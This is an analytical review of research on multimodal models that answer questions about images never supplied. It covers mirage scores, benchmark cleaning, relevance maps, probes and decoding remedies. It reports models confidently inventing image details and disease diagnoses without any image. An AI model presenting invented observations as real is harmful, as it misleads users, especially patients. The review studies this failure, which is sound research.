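A multimodal model without an image can perform worse than the language model it was built on, so removing the image changes more than the available information. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the multimodal model LLaVA-1.5-7B with its underlying language model, Vicuna-1.5-7B, on multiple-choice questions that never had images. Vicuna answered 53.9% correctly and LLaVA only 39.8%. LLaVA was also more overconfident, with its confidence differing from its accuracy by an average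 of 42 percentage points, compared with 20 for Vicuna.

LLaVA answered 88.3% of 4,500 questions about photographs correctly when given the photograph, and 72.3% when given a written description instead. When an image generator turned the same description back into a picture, accuracy rose to 84.4%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model needs some visual input to work normally. The generator may also have helped by adding things that usually appear in such scenes, which would often match the right answer. Either way, a low score without an image can partly reflect an unfamiliar kind of input. Replacing the original image with an unrelated photograph avoids this problem, although someone has to check that the new photograph doesn't contain the thing being asked about.

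For captions, researchers can apply the swap to one word at a time. They keep a finished caption, replace its photograph with a different one, and measure how far each word's probability drops. Suppose "surfboard" has a probability of 80% after "a man on a beach holding a". If that falls to 2% with a photograph of a kitchen, the word depended heavily on the original image. If it falls only to 75%, the earlier words were nearly enough to predict it. This test resembles the language-consistency score from 2018, but it uses the captioning model itself instead of a separate language model.

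### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions about images, without supplying any images. The questions cover 20 categories, from chest X-rays to street scenes. On average, the models described visual details without expressing any doubt over 60% of the time. The paper calls such an invented image a mirage.

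Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas number plate as "BYR 3342" and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. Asked what celestial object the image showed, one model described the rings of Saturn, another the polar ice cap of Mars, and a third the dark plains of the Moon.

The measured mirage rate depends on how the prompt is worded and what counts as a mirage. GPT-5 judged the answers and counted each one as a mirage unless it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. This rule would also have counted answers that drew on general knowledge without describing a picture, so the researchers added "Answer based on the image" to ambiguous questions, such as one about the phase of the moon. When they told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models. The companies' chat applications produced fewer mirages than their programming interfaces, but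 stating that there was one attachment largely removed the difference.

The invented images also tended to show disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing medical image. Diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined. They don't establish why, but reporting bias may contribute, since people mostly publish and ask about medical images when something is wrong.

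These answers are failures, because a good assistant would ask for the missing image. But they don't measure how often the same models invent things when given an image.

### The mirage score

To find out how much of a benchmark a model can answer without looking, Asadi and colleagues define

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%.

On six benchmarks of questions about images or videos, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 kept on average 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images or videos. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with medical benchmarks near the top of that range.

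The mirage score does not correct for lucky guesses. In this experiment, the medical benchmark VQA-RAD consists of yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would get about half of them right. A model that is 70% accurate with images would therefore have a mirage score of about 71% if it only guessed without them. The table corrects for this by subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from the accuracies with and without images before dividing. It uses the paper's published counts and assumes four options per question on MMMU-Pro (university subjects) and five on MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MicroVQA (microscopy).

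| Model | Benchmark | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | MMMU-Pro | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| GPT-5.1 | MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1 | MicroVQA | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MMMU-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MicroVQA | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

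Even after the correction, the models keep a quarter to more than half of their advantage over guessing when the images are removed. But the counts don't support the paper's claim that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them. For Gemini 3 Pro, the images added 39.9 points on MedXpertQA-MM and 36.7 on MicroVQA, slightly more than the model scored without them. The two analyses may have used different runs.

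Some of the accuracy that remains without images comes from real knowledge, since a medical question often describes the patient's symptoms and an expert could narrow down the answer from those alone. Some also comes from familiarity with the benchmarks. Mentioning the benchmark's name in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that it had learned the benchmark's patterns or some of its questions.

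Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model can perform using such patterns by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, on 100,000 questions and answers from the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA, with the images removed. The model learned enough spurious regularities from the questions to outperform all the leading multimodal models on the benchmark's private test set and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

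### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark makers often screen their questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with removing the image without telling the model. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

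They suggest that the model works differently when it behaves as though it had an image, and uses patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. They did not look inside the model to test this, and the warning could also have lowered accuracy by making the model more cautious. Whatever the cause, a benchmark maker who relies on the guessing version will keep some questions that a model can answer without the image.

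### How B-Clean removes questions

B-Clean, the procedure that Asadi and colleagues propose for existing benchmarks, works as follows:

1. Each model in the comparison answers every question without images and without a warning.
2. The researchers remove every question that at least one of the models got right.
3. Optionally, they train a text-only model on the removed questions and the benchmark's training set, and also remove the test questions that this model can answer.
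4. The models answer the remaining questions with images.

They applied it to three models, skipping the third step. The percentages are accuracy with images, before and after the removal.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
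| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

B-Clean removed about three-quarters of the questions from each benchmark, but this overstates how many could be answered from the text. If three models guess independently among four options, at least one will be right on 58% of the questions (1 − 0.75³), even if the text contains no clues. With five options, the figure is 49%. B-Clean therefore removes many questions that require the image.

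The fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret. Removing every question that any model answered correctly without the image leaves a harder set, in which the text often suggests a wrong answer. With the image, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Perhaps the model still chose the wrong answers suggested by the text, which would be evidence that it neglected the image. Difficult questions or mistakes in the answer key could also have caused the low score.

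The order of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reversed on two benchmarks after the cleaning. The gaps between them on the cleaned versions are about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, so these reversals may be due to chance. Asadi and colleagues recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models used in the cleaning, not as an absolute measure.

### A benchmark that collapses without images

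*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result. The researchers took 540 images and their original questions from 21 public benchmarks, covering charts, documents, everyday scenes and other subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four harder questions for each image. It based three of them on the image and either the original question or simpler questions about the image, and the fourth on the image alone.

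Six open models answered the questions with and without the images, and a language model compared their answers with reference answers. The table gives the percentage correct for the original questions and for questions written from the image alone.

| Model | Original, with image | Original, without | From image alone, with image | From image alone, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3 | 8.7 | 42.0 | 3.9 |
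| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2 | 6.7 | 15.9 | 3.7 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8 | 5.2 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 47.2 | 7.0 | 13.2 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B | 45.7 | 5.6 | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.2 11B Vision | 39.8 | 5.4 | 15.2 | 2.6 |

On the original questions, accuracy fell from 40–69% to 5–9%, which corresponds to mirage scores of only 10 to 15%. The design of the questions can produce this difference even if the models use images in the same way. Here are two invented questions about one photograph, with the accuracy that a single model might achieve on questions of each kind:

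| Question | Without image | With image | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the man on the beach carrying a surfboard, a piano, a ladder or a lawnmower? | 90% | 98% | 92% |
| How many stripes are on the surfboard? | 5% | 70% | 7% |

The first question gives the model a setting and a short list of answers, only one of which is likely. The second gives it almost no clues to the answer, and the same is true of questions about a value in a chart or a word on a sign.

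Scores also depend on the rules for answering. Most prompts in *Mirage* told the models to choose one of the options, so a model could score by guessing. Singla and colleagues compared answers with a reference, so a model would have scored nothing for replying that it could not see an image. Their low scores may therefore reflect both a lack of information and honest refusals.

The models also differed. Singla and colleagues ran the no-image test only on small open models, partly because of cost, whereas *Mirage* tested leading closed models. These encode more knowledge and may have memorised more benchmark questions. Running both sets of questions on the same models would separate the effect of the questions from that of the models.

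The low scores without images also weaken the case for what Singla and colleagues infer from the drop on the harder questions, that models rely on the wording and on memorised knowledge. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy with images fell from 69.3% on the original questions to 42.0% on those written from the image alone. But it could answer only 8.7% of the original questions without an image, so losing helpful wording can directly explain only a small part of that drop. The new questions were probably just more difficult. They were also harder to write correctly, since human reviewers changed 42.8% of Gemini's reference answers for them.

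### Does the model ignore an image it is given?

Success without an image shows that a model can answer the question from the text, but the model may still use the image when it has one. For example, a model could guess that a person on a beach is carrying a surfboard, because people on beaches often do, and still answer "kite" when the image shows one.

To find out what a model does with the image, researchers need images that contradict the answer the text suggests. Suppose two models answer 100 questions about what a man on a beach is carrying. The table shows how many times each answers "a surfboard" (the figures are invented).

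| Image supplied | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 |
| Man on a beach with a surfboard | 95 | 95 |
| Man on a beach with a kite | 5 | 70 |
| Kitchen with nobody in it | 2 | 75 |

The first two rows give both models a mirage score of 84%. Only the last two rows show that Model A uses the image and Model B mostly doesn't. The kitchen image is the swapped-image test. The kite image is a harder test, because the scene still suggests a surfboard and the model has to identify the object itself. The edited photographs in the previous section can supply such pairs.

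A simpler warning sign, proposed by Asadi and colleagues, is that a model's answers hardly change when the image is removed. They write that such a system is by definition not basing its reasoning on the image. This goes too far, because a model that checks the photograph and finds the expected surfboard will also give the answer it gave without the photograph. Elsewhere they are more careful and say they do not claim that models never use images. Neither their experiments nor those of Singla and colleagues included the swapped-image test.

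### How a relevance map is made

The comparisons so far treat the model as a closed box. Another approach is to trace a word back through the network to the pixels and earlier words that influenced it. In *Explain and Improve*, Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) adapted a method called layer-wise relevance propagation to captioning models. To explain the word "surfboard", it works as follows:

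1. It starts with the score that the model gave "surfboard", before converting scores to probabilities.
2. It goes back one layer and divides this score among the layer's inputs, in proportion to how much each contributed.
3. It repeats this through the decoder. Some of the score ends up at the earlier words and some at the image features.
4. It continues through the image encoder until every pixel has a share.

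The basic rule for dividing the score of a unit j among its inputs is

share of input i = score of j × (contribution of i to j) / (sum of all contributions to j),

with a small constant added to prevent division by zero. The image encoder uses a variant of this rule.

Suppose a unit with a score of 2 has two inputs. The earlier words contribute +3, and the image features for the man's empty hands contribute −1. The contributions sum to 2, so the words receive 2 × 3/2 = +3 and the image features receive 2 × (−1)/2 = −1. The words supported "surfboard" more strongly than the image features opposed it.

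Sun and colleagues checked the maps by covering the 20 most relevant eight-pixel-wide patches of each image and generating the caption again. The word under study disappeared more often when they chose the patches by relevance than when they used an attention map. Deleting the three most relevant earlier words also lowered the word's probability more than deleting random ones did.

### Weaker image support for false words

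The maps of false words often contained many negative pixels, which suggests that the model had produced those words mainly from the sentence. In one exception, a model called a yellow frisbee a banana. The frisbee's pixels were positive, so the model had used the object and misidentified it. In principle, a relevance map can therefore distinguish misclassification from over-reliance on familiar word sequences.

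Sun and colleagues tested how reliable the difference was on 1,742 uses of 20 common words, 1,027 right and 715 wrong, in captions from a model trained on Flickr30K. They reduced each map to a single number, such as the 5th percentile of its pixel values, and used AUC to measure how well that number separated right words from wrong ones (0.5 is chance).

| Signal | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.602 |
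| Weight given to the image instead of the text | 0.601 |
| Grad-CAM, a map based on gradients | 0.594 |
| Attention map | 0.560 |

All of these results are weak. Given one right word and one wrong word, using the relevance map would correctly identify the wrong one about 60% of the time. The label also covers more than absent objects. The 20 words include "man", "boy" and "background", so some of the wrong words probably misdescribed something in the picture.

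The researchers also measured how much of each map fell inside the box that COCO's annotators had drawn around the object. This score depends on both whether the map is accurate and whether the model used the object. If a model wrote "surfboard" because of the sand, an accurate map would highlight the sand and score badly. Covering parts of the image is a better check on the map because it tests whether those parts affected the word. The same applies to the earlier maps of the words "man" and "woman", since a map that highlights the person could reflect their clothes as much as their face.

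### Why attention maps can mislead

Attention maps are more common than relevance maps because they need no extra calculation. They show how strongly the model weighted each area of the image when it produced a word. In one of the models that Sun and colleagues tested, the attention step combines image and text as

c = (1 − β) × (α₁I₁ + α₂I₂ + …) + β × s,

where I₁, I₂ and so on are the features of different areas, the α weights add up to 1, s represents the text so far, and β is the share given to the text.

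The attention map shows only the α weights. If α is 0.7 for the area around the man's hands, the map highlights his hands whether β is 0.1 or 0.9. But when β is 0.9, that area gets a weight of only 0.07 in the combined result, while the text gets 0.9. Even β doesn't measure all of the text's influence, because the decoder's memory of the sentence also reaches the word predictor by another route.

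The attention weights also can't be negative. A model may give the man's empty hands a high weight and treat them as evidence against a surfboard, but the map will look the same as if it had detected a surfboard there. The earlier finding that a reasoning model gave the image very little attention while writing its answer calls for similar caution, because a decisive feature with a small weight can affect the answer more than an uninformative one with a large weight.

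Relevance maps also have limits. The method used by Sun and colleagues treats the attention weights as fixed, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one area over another. They also note that layer-wise relevance propagation has failed some published sanity checks for explanation methods.

### Classifiers trained on internal states

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's internal state differs when it answers from learned patterns. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from the numbers inside a larger model. The main results are for two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL, answering questions from VQA-RAD, MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA.

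The labels come from comparing each model's answers with and without the image:

- "Mirage-like" means that the two answers reach the same conclusion in similar words.
- "Non-mirage-like" means that without the image, the model said it was uncertain or couldn't answer.
- "Ambiguous" means that the model gave a confident answer without the image but a different one with it. The researchers left these out.

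These labels don't record whether the model used the image. If a model correctly guesses "a surfboard" without the photograph and also recognises the surfboard when shown the photograph, its answer still counts as mirage-like. The probe predicts how the model would behave without the image.

To prevent the probes from relying on the topic of a question, Ben-Levi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times. When some versions produced a mirage-like answer and others did not, they paired one of each. The two versions in a pair had the same image and meaning but different labels.

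The table gives the accuracy of three classifiers trained on these pairs. The first uses only the words of the answer, the second uses the model's internal state when the image is given, and the third uses the difference between the model's internal states with and without the image. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model and benchmark | Words of the answer | Internal state | Difference |
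|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, VQA-RAD | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| Ovis, MedXpertQA | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

The middle column is the most informative. The internal state contains some information about the label that the words of the answer don't reveal, most clearly on VQA-RAD. On the other benchmarks, the probe is sometimes only a few points above chance or above the word classifier. The samples were also small, with only 18 paired examples for Ovis on MedXpertQA.

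The high accuracies in the last column warrant more caution because this classifier receives information from the no-image condition, which also determines the label. If the model's internal state without the image reflects that it is about to refuse, the classifier only has to detect the refusal. The classifier could still be practical for sorting answers, but its accuracy is weak evidence that a model given an image is ignoring it.

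Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages come in two kinds. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. To support this, they measured how much a question's text helps the model:

PHI = log P(right answer | question) − log P(right answer | "What is the answer?").

For Ovis, PHI averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the question made the right answer less probable. If the logarithms are natural, the MMMU-Pro figure means that the question typically made the right answer about 3.3 times as probable. The model still gave many mirage-like answers on VQA-RAD. The researchers attribute these to false images, but the text could also have led the model to a wrong answer without any internal image. They call their explanation a hypothesis and say that testing it would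 require changing the model's internal states and observing the effect on its answers.

### A detector for individual words

A caption can contain one false object among several real ones, so a useful detector has to judge each word separately. *Instruction Lens Score* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this for multimodal models without training a new classifier. An object word is labeled real if the object is in the image and hallucinated if it isn't, which is a simpler label than the one in *Mirage Probes*.

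The method uses the model's internal representation of the instruction, such as "Please describe the image in detail." These words come after the image in the input, so their representations can absorb information from it. A technique called the logit lens converts a representation inside the model into probabilities for words, as if the model were about to produce its next word there. The detector then works as follows:

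1. It finds the highest probability that any word of the instruction gives to the object named in the description.
2. It finds the areas of the image most associated with that object, and measures how similar their representations are to that of the object word.
3. It multiplies the two results.
4. It adds a second score for how well the object word fits the instruction words most associated with it. A weight sets the balance between the two scores.
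5. If the total is below a chosen threshold, it marks the object as hallucinated.

In one of the paper's examples, an image of people skiing has areas that misleadingly suggest a bag. The instruction words give high probabilities to people, snow and skis but a low one to the bag. Suppose the probabilities are 0.50 for the skis and 0.05 for the bag, and the similarities are 0.8 and 0.7. The similarities alone barely separate the two objects, but multiplying them by the probabilities gives 0.40 for the skis and 0.035 for the bag.

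Lai and colleagues compared the first step, which takes its measurement from the instruction words, with the same measurement taken from the image areas, using descriptions of COCO photographs. For every model they tested, the measurement from the instruction words separated real from hallucinated objects better, by at least eight percentage points of AUC. They argue that the instruction words filter out misleading visual information.

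An area of the image wrongly suggested the bag, whereas on an empty beach the whole scene suggests a surfboard. The instruction words combine information from the whole image, so they might give the absent surfboard a high probability too. Running the detector on photographs with an expected object edited out would test this. Comparing the detector with a word's position in the description would also be worthwhile, since Chen and colleagues found position to be almost as informative as the best internal signals.

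## What changes when the training data or the decoding is changed

Remedies can provide better evidence of why a model names an absent object than a detector, which only flags the error. If a model names fewer absent surfboards after researchers break the link between surfboards and beaches in its training data, that link was probably part of the cause.

Researchers usually judge a remedy by its CHAIR scores, but these also fall when a model writes less. Comparing the error rate per caption (CHAIRₛ) with the rate per named object (CHAIRᵢ) gives a rough check on this, because

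objects named per caption = (CHAIRₛ / CHAIRᵢ) × false objects per faulty caption.

Suppose CHAIRₛ is 30% and CHAIRᵢ is 10%. If each faulty caption contains one false object, captions name three objects on average, which is the ratio of the two scores. If a remedy lowers the scores to 6% and 4%, the ratio falls to 1.5, and captions probably name about half as many objects. This estimate is rough because the number of false objects per faulty caption can change too.

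### Swapping objects in the training captions

Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, changed the co-occurrences themselves. They worked with two captioning models: UpDown, which the 2018 hallucination study tested under the name TopDown-BB, and the newer AoA. Their method works as follows:

1. The model receives a list of the objects in the photograph as an extra input. In training the list comes from COCO's labels, and in testing it comes from an object detector.
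2. A program removes adjectives from the objects in the training caption. Otherwise a swap could turn "cute little boy" into "cute little broccoli".
3. The program keeps one object in the caption and replaces another with a third. It makes the same replacement in the list of labels but leaves the photograph as it was.
4. For each training example, a coin flip decides whether the model learns from the original caption or the altered one.

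The researchers compared three rules for choosing the replacement. Let i be the object that stays, k a possible replacement, and Mᵢₖ the number of times the two occur together.

- Uniform sampling gives every object the same chance, 1/N, where N is the number of object types.
- Inverse sampling makes the chance proportional to 1/Mᵢₖ, so it favours objects that rarely appear with i.
- Co-occurrence updating uses the inverse rule but corrects the counts after every swap, adding one for the new pair and subtracting one for the old pair.

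Suppose 100 captions mention a person with one other object, and the program is altering "a person holding a surfboard". (The counts are invented.)

| Object with the person | Count before | Chance, uniform | Chance, inverse | Count after choosing the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surfboard | 60 | 33% | 11% | 59 |
| Kite | 30 | 33% | 22% | 30 |
| Clock | 10 | 33% | 67% | 11 |

The caption becomes "a person holding a clock". Under plain inverse sampling, the clock would keep its 67% chance no matter how many clocks the program had already added, so people with clocks could become a new regularity. Updating prevents this because the clock's chance falls as its count rises, and the three counts gradually even out.

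### Did flattening the co-occurrences help?

The table gives the results on COCO after ordinary training. Higher CIDEr scores are better.

| Training | UpDown: CHAIRₛ | UpDown: CIDEr | AoA: CHAIRₛ | AoA: CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.1% | 108.4 | 9.1% | 111.0 |
| Labels added | 6.4% | 112.7 | 7.1% | 110.0 |
| Labels and uniform swaps | 6.3% | 112.4 | 6.2% | 111.4 |
| Labels and inverse swaps | 6.2% | 112.6 | 6.5% | 112.0 |
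| Labels and updated swaps | 5.9% | 110.7 | 6.2% | 111.3 |

Most of the improvement came from giving the model a list of objects. The best swaps lowered CHAIRₛ by a further 0.5 points for UpDown and 0.9 for AoA, or about 25 and 45 of the 5,000 test captions. With COCO's own labels in place of the detector's, the benefit of updated swaps grew to 0.9 points for UpDown and 1.7 for AoA.

The improvement doesn't seem to come from naming fewer objects. The ratio of the two CHAIR scores stayed close to 1.5 for both models, though Biten and colleagues did not report caption length or coverage. The captions also did not become less distinctive by SPICE-U, which rewards unusual and informative captions.

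After further training for a high CIDEr score, UpDown with labels and updated swaps named an absent object in 5.8% of captions, compared with 11.9% for the original UpDown, and its CIDEr score rose from 121.5 to 125.2. After the same training, AoA's error rate fell from 9.6% to 7.0%, but its CIDEr score dropped from 127.2 to 116.0.

These results are weaker evidence about co-occurrence than they appear. When the researchers kept the adjectives in UpDown's training captions, its error rates with the three kinds of swap were 6.3%, 6.3% and 6.5%, no real improvement on the 6.4% with labels alone. They did not train a model on simplified captions without swaps, so some of UpDown's small gain may come from the simpler captions.

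Besides new pairings, the swaps teach the model to follow the labels. After a swap, the photograph still shows a surfboard, but the caption and the label both name a clock, so the model can predict "clock" only from the label. Biten and colleagues tested this by removing one input at a time. With labels but no image features, the error rate was 35.8% for the model trained without swaps and 20.2% for the one trained with updated swaps. With image features but no labels, the rates were 9.2% and 9.8%. The swaps therefore made the model better at using the labels, but apparently no better at using the image features.

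The results on rare object pairs fit the co-occurrence explanation better. About a quarter of the test photographs contained pairs of objects that occur together in fewer than 200 images. The original models made more errors on these photographs than on the whole test set, and the models trained with updated swaps had a larger advantage on them. A control experiment could distinguish the two explanations by choosing replacements in proportion to their original frequencies, which would teach the model to rely on the labels without making the co-occurrences more uniform.

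### How contrastive decoding works

Contrastive decoding leaves the model as it is and changes how it chooses words. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, run the model twice at each step, once with the clear image and once with a copy distorted by random noise. They then combine the two sets of scores:

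new score = (1 + α) × score with clear image − α × score with distorted image.

The number α sets the strength of the contrast. In terms of probabilities, the rule is

P(word) ∝ P(word | clear)¹⁺ᵅ / P(word | distorted)ᵅ.

Suppose the caption so far is "a man on a beach holding a", the man has a kite, and α is 1. The first two columns are invented, and the third follows from them.

| Next word | Clear image | Distorted image | After the contrast |
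|---|---|---|---|
| surfboard | 50% | 70% | 18% |
| kite | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| phone | 10% | 20% | 2% |

The decoder chooses "kite" over "surfboard" because the probability of "kite" depended on the clear image, while "surfboard" became more probable when the image was harder to make out. This suggests that the support for "surfboard" came mostly from the language prior.

The rule can also promote nonsense. A word with a probability of 0.1% for the clear image and 0.0001% for the distorted one would score higher than every word in the table except "kite". The method therefore excludes words whose probability with the clear image is far below that of the most likely word. This cutoff can improve captions by itself, since ordinary sampling sometimes picks an improbable word. A fair test of the contrast should apply the same cutoff to the ordinary model.

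Another weakness is that the contrast can lower the probability of an expected object that is in the image. Suppose the man is holding a surfboard, and "surfboard" has a probability of 80% with either the clear or the distorted image. "Kite" has 15% with the clear image and 5% with the distorted one, and "phone" has 5% and 15%. The contrast lowers "surfboard" to 63% because the earlier words were enough to predict it without a clear image.

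The method may also miss shortcuts from the background to an object, which matter most here. If noise hides the sand and sea, a model that predicts surfboards from beaches will give "surfboard" a higher probability with the clear image than with the distorted one. The contrast will then strengthen the error, because it favours words that depend on anything in the clear image, including the background. To remove this shortcut, the distorted image would have to keep the beach and hide only whatever the man is holding.

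### More correct answers, or more "yes" answers?

Leng and colleagues tested the method on POPE's yes-or-no questions. The table covers one set of questions from the adversarial version, in which the absent objects are ones you would expect to see in the image. The percentages for absent objects follow from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Present objects accepted, before | After | Absent objects accepted, before | After |
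|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 79% | 89% | 29% | 37% |
| Qwen-VL | 71% | 84% | 20% | 24% |
| InstructBLIP | 84% | 86% | 43% | 36% |

Accuracy and F1 improved for all three models, but only InstructBLIP accepted fewer absent objects. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL answered "yes" more often to questions about both present and absent objects. Their scores rose because they gained more on present objects than they lost on absent ones, so their accuracy on a balanced test improved without a reduction in hallucination.

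Contrastive decoding did less well in a later comparison on free descriptions. In *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it to LLaVA-1.5-7B, and CHAIRₛ worsened from 29.6% to 32.5% and CHAIRᵢ from 9.9% to 11.4%. Accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions barely changed, from 78.8% to 79.2%. The method also slowed the model from 24 word pieces per second to 8.

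The 2026 comparison was run by researchers presenting a rival method, so it was not an independent re-evaluation, and the result may depend on their settings. Chance can also affect small differences. *Retrieval Visual Contrastive Decoding to Mitigate Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), which presents a later variant, reports one CHAIRₛ result for LLaVA-1.5 as 11.08% ± 1.15. The 2026 comparison therefore shows, at most, that the benefit of contrastive decoding does not carry over reliably from yes-or-no questions to descriptions.

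### Adding an object detector to the decoding

Tan and colleagues' own method, Causal Decoding, also combines two predictions, but it brings in information from an object detector:

1. The detector examines the photograph once and gives each type of object a probability. For a photograph of someone cutting a pizza, it gave 0.89 for a pizza, 0.74 for a person, 0.18 for a knife and 0.09 for a fork.
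2. The researchers fine-tune a copy of LLaVA-1.5-7B that receives these probabilities along with the image.
3. At each word, the system combines the predictions of the fine-tuned copy and the original model.

The combination rests on an assumption about what fine-tuning achieves. Tan and colleagues treat the copy as a mixture of an ideal model, with a share of γ, and the original model, with a share of 1 − γ. Rearranging this gives

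P(ideal) = (1 + α) × P(copy) − α × P(original), where α = (1 − γ) / γ.

The researchers used α = 1.5 for descriptions, which corresponds to γ = 0.4. If the original model gives "fork" a probability of 60% and the copy gives it 40%, the ideal probability is 2.5 × 40% − 1.5 × 60% = 10%. But if the copy gives it 30%, the formula gives an impossible −15%, so the mixture assumption can't be exactly true. The researchers avoided negative probabilities by applying the formula to the scores before converting them into probabilities.

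The method is called causal because the information about objects comes from the image alone. If the model has written "knife", that word cannot raise the detector's estimate for a fork. But both language models still use the earlier words to make predictions, so the method does not completely remove the influence of the text.

The table includes a version without the detector's output and, for comparison, a separate method that encourages the model to end its descriptions sooner. The last column is the ratio of the two CHAIR scores.

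| Method | CHAIRₛ | CHAIRᵢ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 29.6% | 9.9% | 3.0 |
| Early stopping | 10.6% | 5.8% | 1.8 |
| Causal Decoding without detected objects | 18.1% | 6.9% | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuned copy alone | 10.8% | 5.4% | 2.0 |
| Causal Decoding | 5.3% | 3.4% | 1.6 |

Causal Decoding had the lowest error rates. The detector clearly contributed, since CHAIRₛ was more than three times as high without it. But the ratio fell by almost half, which suggests that the descriptions also named fewer objects. In the pizza example, the original model wrote 27 words and wrongly mentioned a knife and fork. Causal Decoding wrote 15 words and mentioned neither, but it added that a slice was missing, which Tan and colleagues say may be wrong.

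Early stopping reduced CHAIRₛ by almost two-thirds without improving recognition. On POPE's adversarial questions, the share of absent objects that the model accepted rose from 31% to 40%. (These percentages are calculated from the published recall and share of "yes" answers.) Causal Decoding lowered that share to 28%, a much smaller improvement than it made in descriptions. However, the researchers used a much weaker contrast for POPE (α = 0.1), so its results on POPE and on descriptions are not directly comparable.

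Causal Decoding therefore seems to make better use of the image and also to mention less. The CHAIR comparison does not include coverage, so it can't establish how much each contributes to the result. A separate detector supplies the new information, so the better use of the image should be credited to the whole system. Tan and colleagues found that listing the detected objects in the prompt, with no training, gave an F1 of 85.8 on the adversarial questions, compared with 81.2 for the full method, but that version was more sensitive to the detector's mistakes.

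### Unlearning the link between a scene and an object

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) returns to training. Its method, PURGE, tries to remove a learned association while keeping the ability to recognise the object. The most successful version on most tests works as follows:

1. GPT-4 suggests things that often appear with an object, such as water with boats. A detector measures how strongly each suggestion is present in COCO photographs, and the researchers choose the one that misleads the model most.
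2. They collect photographs of boats without water, called the retain set, and photographs of water without boats, called the forget set. Over all object types, each set has about 8,000 examples.
3. They ask the model whether there is a boat in each photograph. Training makes "yes" more probable for the retain set and less probable for the forget set.

The loss for one example from each set is

−log P(yes | retain) + (2λ/β) × log(1 + [P(yes | forget) / P₀(yes | forget)]^β),

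where P₀ is the probability from the original model, λ controls the strength of forgetting, and β controls how sharply the penalty changes. Because the second term compares the new probability with the old one, the model can reduce the loss by accepting fewer absent boats than before.

The choice of photographs could create a new shortcut. In the training examples, the right answer is always "no" when water is present, so a model could learn to reject boats whenever it detects water. The researchers kept the other two combinations, boats on water and photographs with neither, for evaluation.

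The table gives the results for descriptions. Coverage is the share of annotated objects that a description mentions, measured on another benchmark called AMBER.

| Model | CHAIRₛ, before → after | CHAIR ratio, before → after | Coverage, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 41.2% → 11.3% | 1.7 → 1.7 | 61.0% → 74.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.4% → 9.6% | 1.7 → 2.2 | 62.3% → 85.2% |
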